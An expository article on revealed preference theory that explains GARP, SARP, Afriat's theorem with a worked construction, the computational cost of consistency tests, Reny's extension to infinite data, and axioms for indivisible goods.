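# Inferring preferences from observed choices: revealed preference tests and their computational cost

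## Choice data and what it means to rationalise them

Revealed preference theory is the branch of economics that infers an agent's preferences from its choices. The observer sees prices and purchases but not preferences, and wants to know whether any stable preference could have produced the record and, if so, what it might be. The American economist Paul Samuelson started the subject in 1938. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, found about 22,200 works on Google Scholar published between January 2005 and March 2018 that used the phrase "revealed preference". Part of this literature belongs as much to computer science as to economics, because a computer can answer some questions about a record of choices in moments, while others may take impractically long.

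### Prices, bundles and budgets

A choice data set is a finite list of observations, each consisting of a price vector and the bundle the agent bought at those prices. A price vector lists the price per unit of each good, and a bundle lists the quantity of each good. If the goods are coffee and bread, the price vector (2, 1) means that a unit of coffee costs 2 and a unit of bread costs 1, and the bundle (4, 1) contains four units of coffee and one of bread. At those prices, the bundle costs 2 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 9.

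The budget set contains every bundle the agent can afford. Purchase records often leave out income, so economists usually treat the cost of the chosen bundle as the agent's budget. Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, justify this by assuming that close to every bundle is another the agent likes better, which implies that the agent always spends the whole budget. The convention does not fit a shopper who saves part of this month's wages, unless the observer counts savings as a good.

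A preference is a ranking of all possible bundles. It must be complete, so that it compares any two of them, and transitive, so that if x ranks at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z. A utility function represents a preference by giving each bundle a score, with higher scores for better bundles. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all leaves the preference unchanged. A preference or utility function is monotone if it ranks one bundle above another whenever the first has more of at least one good and no less of any other.

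A preference or utility function rationalises a data set if every observed choice is a best affordable bundle under it. The agent may have passed over other affordable bundles that were just as good. Strict rationalisation requires the chosen bundle to be the only best one in its budget set.

### Why the theory has to restrict preferences

Without some further condition, any choices can be rationalised, even those of an agent that picks at random or reverses itself daily. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a constant utility function rationalises every data set. If every bundle has the same utility, then whatever the agent bought was a best affordable bundle.

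Economists encountered this problem before they formalised it. Samuelson (1970), in *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, recalled that utility theory was close to a tautology before the mid-1930s. Austrian economists insisted that people maximise their utility, and when asked what utility was, they replied in effect that people would not have acted as they did unless doing so satisfied them most.

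Requiring the utility function to be monotone rules out constant functions, since they assign a bundle the same utility when a loaf of bread is added. Requiring strict rationalisation also rules them out, because under a constant function all affordable bundles tie and none is the only best. The observer imposes either condition before looking at the data.

### Revealed preference, and a record that fails

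Bundle x is revealed preferred to bundle y if the agent bought x when it could have afforded y, and strictly revealed preferred if y cost less than x at the time.

Suppose that a monotone utility function U rationalises the data. If x is revealed preferred to y, then U(x) ≥ U(y), because x was a best choice and y was available. If y cost less than x, then U(x) > U(y), because the agent could have bought y and spent the money left over on a little more of every good. That larger bundle has higher utility than y, and x is at least as good as the larger bundle.

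Two observations are enough to show a record that no monotone utility function can rationalise.

| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of that bundle | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (4, 1) | 9 | 6 |
| (1, 2) | (1, 4) | 9 | 6 |

On the first occasion, at prices (2, 1), the agent spent 9 on (4, 1) when (1, 4) would have cost 6, so (4, 1) is strictly revealed preferred to (1, 4). On the second occasion, at prices (1, 2), it did the reverse. These choices contradict each other. On the first occasion the agent could have spent the same 9 on (2, 5), which has one more unit of each good than (1, 4). It took (4, 1) instead, so (4, 1) must score higher than (1, 4). On the second occasion it could have bought (5, 2), which has one more unit of each good than (4, 1), but it took (1, 4), so (1, 4) must also score higher than (4, 1).

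The choices are inconsistent because the agent bought four units of whichever good was more expensive. Had it bought (1, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (4, 1) at prices (1, 2), each purchase would have cost 6 and the other bundle 9. Neither bundle would then be revealed preferred to the other, so the choices would be consistent with a monotone utility.

Contradictions can also run through longer chains, in which x is revealed preferred to y, y to z, and z back to x. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) covers chains of every length by requiring that no cycle of revealed preferences contain a strict one. Dziewulski and colleagues explain why every monotone utility maximiser satisfies it. Utility cannot rise from one bundle to the next along a cycle, and it falls at any strict link, so a cycle with a strict link would require the starting bundle to have a higher utility than itself.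 The converse is much less obvious. Afriat's theorem states that when goods are divisible (available in any quantity), data satisfying GARP always have a monotone rationalisation.

The strong axiom of revealed preference, or SARP, is more demanding than GARP. It forbids any cycle of revealed preferences among distinct bundles, whether or not any of those preferences is strict. The two axioms therefore treat ties differently. If an agent faces prices (1, 1) twice and buys (1, 2) the first time and (2, 1) the second, both bundles cost 3, so each is revealed preferred to the other, though neither strictly. These choices satisfy GARP but violate SARP. A utility function that adds up the units rationalises them, but no utility function does so strictly, because two different bundles cannot each be the only best choice from the same budget set.

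### From Samuelson to Varian

Samuelson opened the subject in *Economica* in 1938 because he wanted to get rid of utility. He observed that economists had already dropped the idea that they could measure it, yet their analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed instead a condition on purchases alone, now called the weak axiom: if x is revealed preferred to a different bundle y, then y is not revealed preferred to x. He later said the idea came to him during an argument with Gottfried Haberler, one of his teachers at Harvard, when he realised that prices and quantities observed in just two situations could refute the hypothesis that a consumer maximises anything.

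The weak axiom rules out only contradictions between pairs of choices. This is enough when there are two goods, but with three, choices can satisfy the axiom and still be contradictory. Suppose an agent buys one unit of good 1 at prices (2, 1, 3), one unit of good 2 at prices (3, 2, 1) and one unit of good 3 at prices (1, 3, 2). Each purchase costs 2. The agent could have bought a unit of good 2 for 1 on the first occasion, good 3 for 1 on the second, and good 1 for 1 on the third. A unit of the remaining good cost 3 each time, which the agent could not afford. Good 1 is therefore strictly revealed preferred to good 2, good 2 to good 3, and good 3 to good 1, but no two goods are each revealed preferred to the other.

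Samuelson remembered conjecturing that a ban on such longer chains would close the gap. He could not prove it, even with help from leading mathematicians, and let himself be persuaded to leave it out of the published paper. Fostel and colleagues write instead that he thought the weak axiom was sufficient as it stood. In either case, Hendrik Houthakker stated the strong axiom in 1950 and proved that it closes the gap.

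Samuelson and Houthakker supposed that the observer knows the agent's entire demand function, the rule that names the bundle chosen at every price vector and income, which no observer ever does. According to Demuynck and Hjertstrand, Sydney Afriat's contribution in 1967 was to work from a finite set of observed choices instead. He found a condition, slightly weaker than the strong axiom, that is necessary and sufficient for such choices to be rationalised, and called it cyclical consistency. Hal Varian, who thought Afriat's versions awkward to test directly, put the condition into its present form in 1982, named it GARP and supplied a fast way to check it. Samuelson had hoped to do without utility functions, but an observer whose data pass this test can write one down.

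### Easy problems and hard ones

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a computing task by counting elementary steps, such as additions and comparisons, and asking how the count grows with the size of the input in the worst case. Smeulders (2015), in *Testing Theories of Choice Behaviour*, gives the example of a method that needs at most 3n³ + n² steps to check n observations. For large n the n³ term dominates, so computer scientists say the method takes on the order of n³ steps. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, and a problem with such an algorithm counts as easy. Exponential growth is much worse, since for 60 observations n³ is 216,000, while 2ⁿ is more than a billion billion.

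Here is a small example of a hard problem. A shop has one each of five items, priced at 4, 7, 12, 15 and 21. Can a shopper spend exactly 31? Yes, by buying the items at 4, 12 and 15. Checking this answer takes one sum, but finding it may mean trying many selections. Five items allow only 32 selections, which are easy to try, but each further item doubles the number, and 60 items allow about a billion billion. No known method solves every such puzzle in time polynomial in the total number of digits in the prices.

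Problems of this kind, where a yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, form the class NP. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The exact-bill puzzle is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists, but no one has proved that it doesn't, so careful statements of hardness include the condition "unless P = NP", where P is the class of problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve.

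A problem can be easy even when there are a huge number of candidates to check. Fostel and colleagues note that there are exponentially many possible cycles, but Varian's method tests for a GARP violation in about n³ steps without searching through them all. NP-hardness describes the worst case. Smeulders stresses that special cases of an NP-hard problem can be easy when the data have helpful structure, such as few goods.

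These computational limits have shaped empirical work. Smeulders quotes Kitamura and Stoye, who in 2014 wanted to test a model of rational choice on 25 periods of data but found the computation prohibitive and worked with blocks of eight consecutive periods instead. The limits are becoming more restrictive as researchers obtain records of individual households' shopping over long stretches of time.

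### Five tasks with different costs

People use "recovering preferences from choices" loosely to cover several tasks. Crawford and De Rock (2013) separate the consistency test from recovering preferences and forecasting behaviour. To analyse how much computation is needed, it helps to distinguish five tasks: testing whether the data are consistent, constructing a utility function, maximising that function on a new budget, measuring how inconsistent the data are, and identifying what the agent values.

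A consistency test only has to return a yes or a no, while constructing a utility function requires an explicit formula that scores every bundle and makes each observed choice optimal. With divisible goods both tasks are easy. Fostel and colleagues show that the construction, like Varian's test, takes on the order of n³ steps.

To predict a choice at new prices, the observer has to find the affordable bundle that the formula scores highest, which can be harder than scoring a given bundle. The difficulty now depends on the number of goods as well as the number of observations. In the earlier example of the shelf of five items, if the agent values each item at exactly its price, a selection's utility is its total cost, which takes one sum to compute. But with 31 to spend, the best selection has a utility of 31 only if some selection costs exactly 31, so a quick general method for finding the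 best selection would also solve the exact-bill puzzle. Utility functions that are simple to write down can therefore be NP-hard to maximise when goods come only in whole units.

Failing the test doesn't distinguish one small inconsistency from widespread inconsistency, so when data fail, we also need to measure how inconsistent they are. Some measures are harder to compute than others. The Afriat efficiency index is the largest share of each budget that can be kept while the data still pass GARP, which is two thirds for the violation above. *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, by Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, gives a polynomial-time algorithm for this index and proves that other well-known indices are NP-hard to compute.

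Faster computers would not fully solve the last task, identifying what the agent values, because different preferences can explain the same choices. In the consistent version of the two-observation record, the agent bought (1, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (4, 1) at prices (1, 2). It could not afford the other bundle at either observation, so one monotone utility function that fits the data ranks (1, 4) higher and another ranks (4, 1) higher. Fostel and colleagues prove more generally that if all the other observed bundles were too expensive at every observation, the standard construction can produce a rationalising utility function that ranks the observed bundles in any order. They caution readers "against imputing too much meaning" to the function the construction yields.

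## Afriat's theorem and the test for divisible goods

Afriat's theorem shows that, for divisible goods, a finite set of observed choices could have come from an agent with a stable preference if and only if it satisfies GARP. The proof also gives a method for constructing an explicit utility function from any data set that passes the test, using only arithmetic and comparisons.

Three purchases of two goods are enough to show every step.

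| Observation | Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of A's bundle | Cost of B's bundle | Cost of C's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| B | (1, 2) | (4, 1) | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| C | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 9 | 9 | 4 |

At observation A the agent spent 6, and the other two bundles would have cost 5 and 3, so A's bundle is strictly revealed preferred to both. At B the agent spent 6, and C's bundle would have cost 5, so B's bundle is strictly revealed preferred to C's. At C the agent could afford neither of the other bundles. The revealed order is A, B, C, which has no cycles, so the data satisfy GARP.

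### Four equivalent conditions

The theorem uses d(t, s), the cost of bundle s at observation t's prices minus what the agent spent at t. It is negative if s was cheaper than the bundle the agent bought, zero if s cost the same, and positive if the agent could not afford s. In the example, d(A, B) = 5 − 6 = −1 and d(B, A) = 9 − 6 = 3.

A preference is locally non-satiated if every bundle has others arbitrarily close to it that the agent likes better. A utility function is continuous if it has no jumps. It is concave if the utility of a weighted average of two bundles is never below the same weighted average of their utilities. For example, combining half of each bundle gives at least the average of their utilities.

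As Dziewulski and colleagues present the theorem, the following four conditions on a finite choice data set with positive prices are equivalent.

1. Some locally non-satiated preference rationalises the data.
2. The data satisfy GARP.
3. The Afriat inequalities have a solution: there is a number u(t) and a positive multiplier λ(t) for each observation such that u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × d(t, s) for every pair of observations s and t.
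4. Some continuous, concave and monotone utility function rationalises the data.

The Afriat inequalities are easier to understand if we assume the agent has a smooth concave utility function. At a best affordable bundle t that contains some of every good, the last unit of money adds the same utility, λ(t), whichever good the agent spends it on. A concave function lies on or below its tangent at any point, so the utility of bundle s is at most the utility of bundle t plus λ(t) times the difference in cost, as the inequality requires. *New developments in revealed preference theory*, a 2019 survey, describes the inequalities as fitting the data to first-order conditions, the equations that characterise an optimum. The observer knows neither the utilities nor the multipliers λ(t), and checks only whether some set of numbers satisfies the inequalities.

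### The proof

The proof shows that a well-behaved utility function implies a non-satiated preference, which implies GARP, which implies the Afriat inequalities, which in turn imply a well-behaved utility function.

If a utility function is monotone, a little more of every good is always better, so the preference it represents is locally non-satiated.

Suppose a locally non-satiated preference rationalises the data. If bundle s cost less than bundle t at t's prices, then so did every bundle close enough to s. By local non-satiation, one of those nearby bundles is better than s. The agent chose t when they could afford that bundle, so t is at least as good as it and strictly better than s. A cycle of revealed preferences with a strict link would then make some bundle better than itself, so the data satisfy GARP. This argument requires goods that can vary by small amounts, so it fails when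 they come only in whole units.

The hard part is finding the numbers when all we know is that GARP holds. Dziewulski and colleagues find them by starting with the most preferred observations and working downwards. Observation t leads to s if a chain of revealed preferences runs from t to s, and t stands above s if t leads to s but s does not lead to t. The rank of an observation is the number of observations in the longest sequence that ends with it and in which each member stands above the next. An observation with nothing above it has rank 1.

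If j has an earlier rank than i, the agent could not afford bundle j at observation i, so d(i, j) is positive. If the agent could have afforded it, i would lead to j, and i would then either stand above j or share its rank. If i and j have the same rank, d(i, j) is at least zero. To see why, suppose bundle j was strictly cheaper than bundle i at observation i. Then i leads to j, and since i does not stand above j, j must also lead to i. This creates a cycle with a strict link, which violates GARP. The construction uses GARP only in this step.

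The recipe assigns utility number 0 and multiplier 1 to every observation of rank 1, then goes through the later ranks in order. All observations of a rank share one utility number, the smallest of 0 and all the values u(j) + λ(j) × d(j, k), where j has an earlier rank and k belongs to the current one. For each observation i in the current rank, the multiplier λ(i) is the largest of 1 and all the ratios (u(j) − u(i)) / d(i, j), where j has an earlier rank. The denominators are positive, as shown above.

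These numbers satisfy the Afriat inequality u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × d(t, s) for every pair:

- If t has the earlier rank, the right-hand side is one of the values over which the recipe took the minimum to get u(s).
- If s and t have the same rank, u(s) equals u(t), and d(t, s) is at least zero.
- If s has the earlier rank, λ(t) is at least (u(s) − u(t)) / d(t, s), and multiplying through by d(t, s) gives the inequality.

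In the example, A has rank 1, B rank 2 and C rank 3, so u(A) = 0 and λ(A) = 1. For B, the only candidate besides 0 is u(A) + λ(A) × d(A, B) = −1, so u(B) = −1. The ratio for its multiplier is (0 + 1) / 3, which is below 1, so λ(B) = 1. For C, the candidates are 0 − 3 = −3 from A and −1 − 1 = −2 from B, so u(C) = −3. The ratios for its multiplier are 3/5 and 2/5, both below 1, so λ(C) = 1.

Multipliers are not always 1. If the agent had bought (4, 1) at prices (1, 0.75), A's bundle would have cost only 0.5 more than B's, so the ratio would have been 1 / 0.5 and the recipe would have given λ(B) = 2.

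The last step builds a utility function from the numbers u(t) and λ(t). Each observation t defines a function of the bundle x, equal to u(t) plus λ(t) times the difference between the cost of x at t's prices and what the agent spent at t. The utility U(x) is the minimum of these functions at x. Each is a straight-line function that rises with the quantity of each good, and there are finitely many of them, so U is continuous, concave and monotone.

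This function rationalises the data. At the bundle bought at t, observation t's piece equals u(t), and by the Afriat inequalities no other piece is lower, so the bundle has utility u(t). For any other bundle affordable at t, observation t's piece is at most u(t), so its utility is also at most u(t). No affordable bundle therefore has higher utility than the one the agent bought.

For the three purchases, with x₁ and x₂ as the quantities of the two goods, the function is

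U(x) = min{x₁ + x₂ − 6, x₁ + 2x₂ − 7, 2x₁ + x₂ − 7}.

| Bundle | x₁ + x₂ − 6 | x₁ + 2x₂ − 7 | 2x₁ + x₂ − 7 | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (3, 3) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B: (4, 1) | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| C: (1, 2) | −3 | −2 | −3 | −3 |

At A's prices, any affordable bundle satisfies x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6, so its utility is at most 0. At B's prices, it satisfies x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 6, so its utility is at most −1. At C's prices, it satisfies 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, so its utility is at most −3. The bundle the agent chose reaches the maximum in each case.

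### Why concavity and continuity add nothing to test

The theorem assumes only that some non-satiated preference lies behind the choices, which is a very weak assumption, and concludes that a continuous, concave and monotone utility function can explain them. A finite record of purchases from ordinary budgets therefore cannot refute concavity or continuity without also refuting maximisation.

This is surprising because concavity implies that people like mixtures at least as much as extremes, which looks like a substantial claim. Consider an agent who dislikes mixtures and has the utility function x₁² + x₂², which gives (4, 0) a utility of 16 and (2, 2) a utility of only 8. If prices are unequal, it spends everything on the cheaper good, and if they are equal, it picks one good or the other. An agent with the concave utility x₁ + x₂ could have made exactly the same choices, even though it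 is indifferent between (2, 2) and (4, 0). Choices from linear budgets don't reveal where a preference fails to be concave. In this example, the first agent never buys (2, 2), because every budget that contains it also contains something that agent likes better.

Continuity is untestable for a simpler reason. A finite set of observations constrains utility at only finitely many bundles and on finitely many budget sets, so a continuous function can always connect the values.

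The concavity result depends on constant unit prices. Dziewulski and colleagues report that when unit prices change with quantity, GARP still characterises the data that a continuous monotone utility can rationalise, but some of those data cannot be rationalised by a concave one. Concavity adds no further restriction if the cost of a bundle is a concave function of the quantities, as with some quantity discounts.

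GARP can be a weak test even of maximisation. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on price variation, the probability that a shopper who divides spending at random violates GARP shrinks exponentially with the number of goods.

### How fast a computer can check GARP

Every test starts by turning the data into a graph. Each observation becomes a node, and an arrow runs from t to s if the agent could afford bundle s at t. The arrow is strict if bundle s cost less at t than the bundle the agent chose. With n observations, there are about n² ordered pairs to compare. Each comparison takes one multiplication per good, which the usual operation counts leave out.

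Varian's method finds every pair of observations i and j where i leads to j, directly or through a chain. This set of pairs is called the transitive closure. Varian used Warshall's algorithm, which takes each observation k in turn and, for every pair i and j, records that i leads to j if i leads to k and k leads to j. With n observations, this takes n rounds of n² checks, or about n³ steps. The data violate GARP if some i leads to some j and bundle i was strictly cheaper than bundle j at the prices in observation j.

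Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma, in *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, reduced this to about n² steps by avoiding the transitive closure. They divide the graph into strongly connected components, the largest groups of observations in which each one leads to every other. The data satisfy GARP exactly when no strict arrow has both ends in the same component. If a strict arrow runs from t to s within a component, then s leads back to t, which forms a cycle that violates GARP. Conversely, if GARP fails, some cycle contains a strict arrow. All the observations on a cycle lead to one another, so that arrow has both ends in the same component.

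Tarjan's algorithm finds the components in a single search that follows each arrow once. The search moves from node to node along the arrows and detects a cycle when it reaches a node already on its current path. Since there are at most about n² arrows, the search and the final check for strict arrows each take at most on the order of n² steps. For 10,000 observations, that is about a hundred million steps, compared with a trillion for a method of order n³.

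In the three-purchase example, the arrows run from A to B, A to C and B to C. They form no cycle, so each observation is its own component and the data pass the test.

SARP is no harder to test. If all the bundles are distinct, it holds exactly when the graph has no cycles, which a search can check in O(n²) steps.

Talla Nobibon and colleagues prove that no algorithm of a standard kind can test GARP in fewer than order n log n steps. They start from the problem of deciding whether a list of integers contains a repeat, which has a known lower bound, and turn the list into a choice data set. Each integer corresponds to one good and one observation. In that observation, the agent buys one unit of the good at a price 0.1 above the integer. In all other observations, the good's price is 0.1 below the integer.

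Suppose the list is 5, 8, 5. At the first observation the agent buys good 1 at 5.1 when good 3 costs 4.9, and at the third it buys good 3 at 5.1 when good 1 costs 4.9. The repeated 5 therefore violates GARP, because each good is chosen when the other is cheaper. The 8 causes no violation because good 2 costs 7.9 whenever the agent buys another good, which is more than the 5.1 it spends. The data satisfy GARP exactly when the integers are all different, so a faster test of GARP would also find repeats faster than the known bound allows.

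There is still a gap between n log n and n². The construction uses as many goods as observations, so it doesn't settle how quickly one could test a long record of only a few goods. The question rarely matters in practice, since even the cubic method is fast enough for a household's shopping history. When data fail the test, analysts can rerun it on shrunken budgets to find the Afriat efficiency index.

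### Linear programming, for the test and for prediction

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, and algorithms solve such problems in polynomial time. The Afriat inequalities are linear in the unknowns u(t) and λ(t) because the prices and bundles are data. The only adjustment is to require each multiplier λ(t) to be at least 1 rather than just positive. This excludes no data sets, since multiplying all the utility numbers and multipliers by the same positive constant preserves the inequalities.

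For n observations, the linear program has 2n unknowns and n(n − 1) Afriat inequalities. Three observations give six of each, and a thousand give 2,000 unknowns and 999,000 inequalities. The data satisfy GARP exactly when a solution exists, and the solution gives the analyst a utility function. Graph methods test GARP faster, but the linear program directly returns values for the unknowns, and the analyst can add other linear conditions on them.

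An analyst can also compute the numbers without a solver by following the recipe from the proof. Once a computer has found the components, it can rank the observations and compute the numbers in about n² further steps, because the recipe uses each pair of observations only a fixed number of times. *Afriat's Theorem and Negative Cycles* instead computes the numbers from shortest paths in a network. This method needs a cubic-time check first, then order n² steps to obtain the numbers.

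Predicting what the agent would buy on a new budget, the third of the five tasks, means maximising U. For divisible goods this is also a linear program. It adds a variable z, which can be no larger than any of the pieces of U, and maximises z subject to the budget. At the solution, z equals the smallest piece, which is the utility of the chosen bundle. The program has one more unknown than there are goods. Its constraints are one inequality for each observation, the budget, and the requirement that quantities not be negative.

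At prices (3, 2) and income 10, the program for the example is to maximise z subject to

- z ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 6
- z ≤ x₁ + 2x₂ − 7
- z ≤ 2x₁ + x₂ − 7
- 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 10, with x₁ and x₂ at least 0.

The answer is the bundle (1, 3.5), which costs exactly 10 and has utility −1.5. No affordable bundle does better, because the smallest piece can't exceed the average of A's and C's pieces, which is (3x₁ + 2x₂)/2 − 6.5. An affordable bundle has 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 10, so this average is at most 5 − 6.5 = −1.5.

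The prediction is easy to compute, but it depends on which utility function the analyst constructs. The numbers 0, −2 and −4, again with all multipliers equal to 1, also satisfy the Afriat inequalities for these purchases. They give the function min{x₁ + x₂ − 6, x₁ + 2x₂ − 8, 2x₁ + x₂ − 8}, which also explains all three choices. At prices (3, 2) and income 10, its best bundle is (2, 2) rather than (1, 3.5). *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that many utility functions can fit the same finite data set.

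### What SARP adds

Afriat's construction often leaves ties. In the example, the function U gives utility 0 to (3, 3), the agent's purchase at observation A, and to every other bundle on the line from (5, 1) to (1, 5), all of which cost 6. Under U, the other bundles on that line are as good a choice as the one the agent bought, and none of the bundles it could have bought is better.

To get a demand function, we need a utility function without such ties. A finite data set satisfies SARP if and only if some preference that generates a demand function rationalises it. Dziewulski and colleagues credit this result to Matzkin and Richter in 1991, with a later improvement by Lee and Wong. The utility function can then be continuous, monotone and strictly concave, meaning that the utility of a mixture of two different bundles is always higher than the same mixture of their utilities. Such a function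 cannot have two best bundles in one budget set, because the bundle halfway between them would be affordable and better.

The proof needs only small changes to Afriat's. The recipe now subtracts 1 from each candidate for a utility number and adds 1 to the numerator of each ratio for a multiplier, which makes the Afriat inequalities strict for distinct bundles. Because they are strict, a small curved penalty can be subtracted from each straight piece. The penalty is zero at the bundle bought at that observation and positive everywhere else, so each purchase becomes the only best choice from its budget. For the three purchases, which satisfy SARP, the new recipe produces the numbers 0, −2 and −4 that gave the alternative prediction.

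Even SARP does not guarantee a smooth utility function. If an agent buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 2) and again at prices (2, 1), the data satisfy SARP because only one bundle appears. But a smooth utility function has a single marginal rate of substitution at (1, 1), which cannot equal both price ratios, so any utility function that rationalises the data must have a kink there. If the data satisfy SARP and the agent never buys the same bundle at two different price vectors, an infinitely differentiable utility function can rationalise the data.

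### Infinitely many observations

Real choice data are finite, but a demand function amounts to an infinite data set, with one observation for every combination of prices and income. Afriat's construction does not extend to such a data set, because there may be no most preferred observation to start from and the minimum of infinitely many pieces need not exist.

Nevertheless, Reny (2014), in *A Characterization of Rationalizable Consumer Behavior*, proved that any data set, finite or infinite, satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function rationalises it. Reny's definition of rationalising also requires the function to assign strictly lower utility to any bundle that costs less than the chosen one. So if an agent's demand function is inconsistent with utility maximisation, finitely many choices are enough to show this, because a cycle that violates GARP has finitely many links.

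Reny replaced Afriat's construction with one that has no multipliers. It scores a bundle x using chains of observations. A chain starts at an observation where the agent could afford x, and each later observation is one where the agent could afford the bundle bought at the previous one. Each observation adds the cost of that affordable bundle at that observation's prices minus what the agent spent, which is zero or negative. The utility of x is the lowest total that any chain can reach. Under GARP, any cycle in a chain adds exactly zero, so the totals for a finite data set cannot fall without limit. A bundle that was never affordable gets a score between 0 and 1 from a fixed function. For the three purchases, this method again gives 0, −1 and −3. C's bundle scores −3 through A alone, which is lower than the −2 it gets through B and then A. Reny extends the construction to infinite data by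 a limiting argument.

The resulting utility function has fewer good properties than Afriat's. It rises when the quantity of every good rises. When only some quantities rise, it never falls but may stay level, so it need not be fully monotone. Dziewulski and colleagues knew of no proof that full monotonicity is possible or impossible. The function is quasiconcave, which means that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two, but it need not be concave or continuous.

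One of Reny's examples shows why continuity can fail. An agent buys (0, 1) at prices (1, 2). It also buys (1, 0) at prices (1/2, 1), (2/3, 1), (3/4, 1) and so on, with the price of good 1 rising towards 1. The first purchase cost 2 when (1, 0) cost 1, so (0, 1) must have strictly higher utility than (1, 0). But for any y below 1, the bundle (0, y) cost less than (1, 0) at some observation where the agent bought (1, 0), so it must have strictly lower utility. Utility therefore has to jump as the quantity of good 2 reaches one. With any finite selection of these purchases, a continuous utility function could instead rise over a small interval just below one unit, which is why Afriat's theorem can guarantee continuity and Reny's cannot.

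Reny uses the utility function x₂ + √(x₁ + x₂²) to show that concavity can fail when the data set is infinite. Its indifference curves, the sets of bundles with equal utility, are straight lines that are not parallel. Mathematicians have long known that no rescaling of the scores makes such a function concave, and the choices it produces over all budgets fit no concave utility. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019), which derives Reny's theorem from Afriat's by a short argument in logic, cites earlier work on the conditions, stronger than GARP, that an infinite data set must meet to have a concave rationalisation. Reny also constructs an infinite data set that satisfies SARP, although no utility function makes every purchase the only best choice.

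De Pascale and Pegon (2026), in *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem*, extend the theorem further, to zero and negative prices and to some spaces with infinitely many goods. They also weaken GARP, forbidding only cycles in which every link is strict. Their utility function is guaranteed to rank the chosen bundle above any that cost less, but unlike Afriat's, it may rank the chosen bundle below others that cost the same. Suppose an agent buys (1, 2) at prices (1, 1) and (3, 0) at prices (2, 1). Both bundles cost 3 on the first occasion, but (1, 2) was cheaper on the second, so the data violate GARP but pass the weaker test. The utility function must then rank (3, 0) above (1, 2), even though the agent chose (1, 2) when both cost the same. Their existence proof relies on the axiom of choice, so it provides no procedure like Afriat's for computing the function.

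## Consistency tests for indivisible goods, and where the hardness lies

Afriat's theorem applies to goods that an agent can buy in any quantity, but cars, cinema tickets and boxes of cereal come only in whole units. An agent buying such goods can maximise a monotone utility function and still violate GARP.

### How a utility maximiser can violate GARP

Dziewulski and colleagues give an example with two observations. The agent's utility is the number of units it buys, U = x₁ + x₂. At prices (3, 2) it buys (1, 0), and at prices (2, 3) it buys (0, 1), spending 3 each time. Each time, the other bundle would have cost 2, so each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other and the data violate GARP. Yet the agent made no mistake, because with 3 to spend it could afford at most one unit in total, and it is indifferent between the two goods.

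The proof that maximisers satisfy GARP relies on spending the money left over from a cheaper bundle on a little more of some good. Here, buying (0, 1) at prices (3, 2) leaves 1 unspent, which is too little to buy another unit of either good, so a cheaper bundle need not be worse. The proof's spending step assumes local non-satiation, which cannot hold here because two different bundles of whole units are always at least one unit apart.

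The indivisibility of goods does not explain every violation of a consistency test. *Revealed Preference in a Discrete Consumption Space* (Polisson and Quah, 2012) compares two records in which the agent buys the same bundles at different prices.

| Record | Prices | Bundle bought | Spent | Cost of the other bundle | Money left over from the other bundle | Price of the cheapest unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
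| 1 | (3, 3) | (1, 2) | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | (6, 2) | (2, 0) | 12 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (4, 3) | (1, 2) | 10 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | (5, 2) | (2, 0) | 10 | 9 | 1 | 2 |

Both records violate GARP, but only record 1 is irrational. At prices (6, 2), the agent spent 12 on (2, 0) when it could have bought (1, 3) for the same amount. So (2, 0) is at least as good as (1, 3), which is better than (1, 2). But at prices (3, 3), the agent chose (1, 2) when it could have bought (2, 0), which contradicts this ranking. In record 2, the leftover money is never enough to buy another unit, so a monotone utility function that assigns (1, 2) and (2, 0) the same value explains both choices.

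### Axioms that count whole units

*Afriat's Theorem for Indivisible Goods* (Forges and Iehlé, 2013) changes when a revealed preference counts as strict. Under GARP, it is strict whenever the other bundle was cheaper than the chosen one. Under the paper's discrete axiom of revealed preference, DARP, it is strict only if the agent could have bought the other bundle plus one more unit of every good. A stronger axiom, DARP*, requires only that the agent could have bought the other bundle plus one more unit of the cheapest good. Each axiom forbids cycles of revealed preferences in which at least one preference is strict under its definition.

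The two axioms correspond to two meanings of "more is better". Data satisfy DARP* if and only if some monotone utility function over whole-unit bundles rationalises them. Checking the cheapest good is enough because an agent that cannot afford another unit of that good cannot afford another unit of any good. DARP is the corresponding test for weakly monotone utility, which has to rise only when the quantity of every good rises. An agent that values shoes only in pairs has such a utility function, since an extra left shoe adds nothing. With divisible goods and positive prices, the distinction does not affect the test, because any leftover money buys a little of everything.

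The (1, 0) and (0, 1) example and record 2 pass both tests. Record 1 fails DARP* but passes DARP, since one unit of each good would have cost 6 at the first prices and 8 at the second. The earlier inconsistent record, with (4, 1) bought at prices (2, 1) and (1, 4) at prices (1, 2), fails both tests. At each set of prices, buying the other bundle would have left 3, exactly the price of one unit of each good.

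GARP implies DARP*, which implies DARP. The introduction to Forges and Iehlé's paper reverses the implication between GARP and DARP, but their later comparison of the axioms states it correctly.

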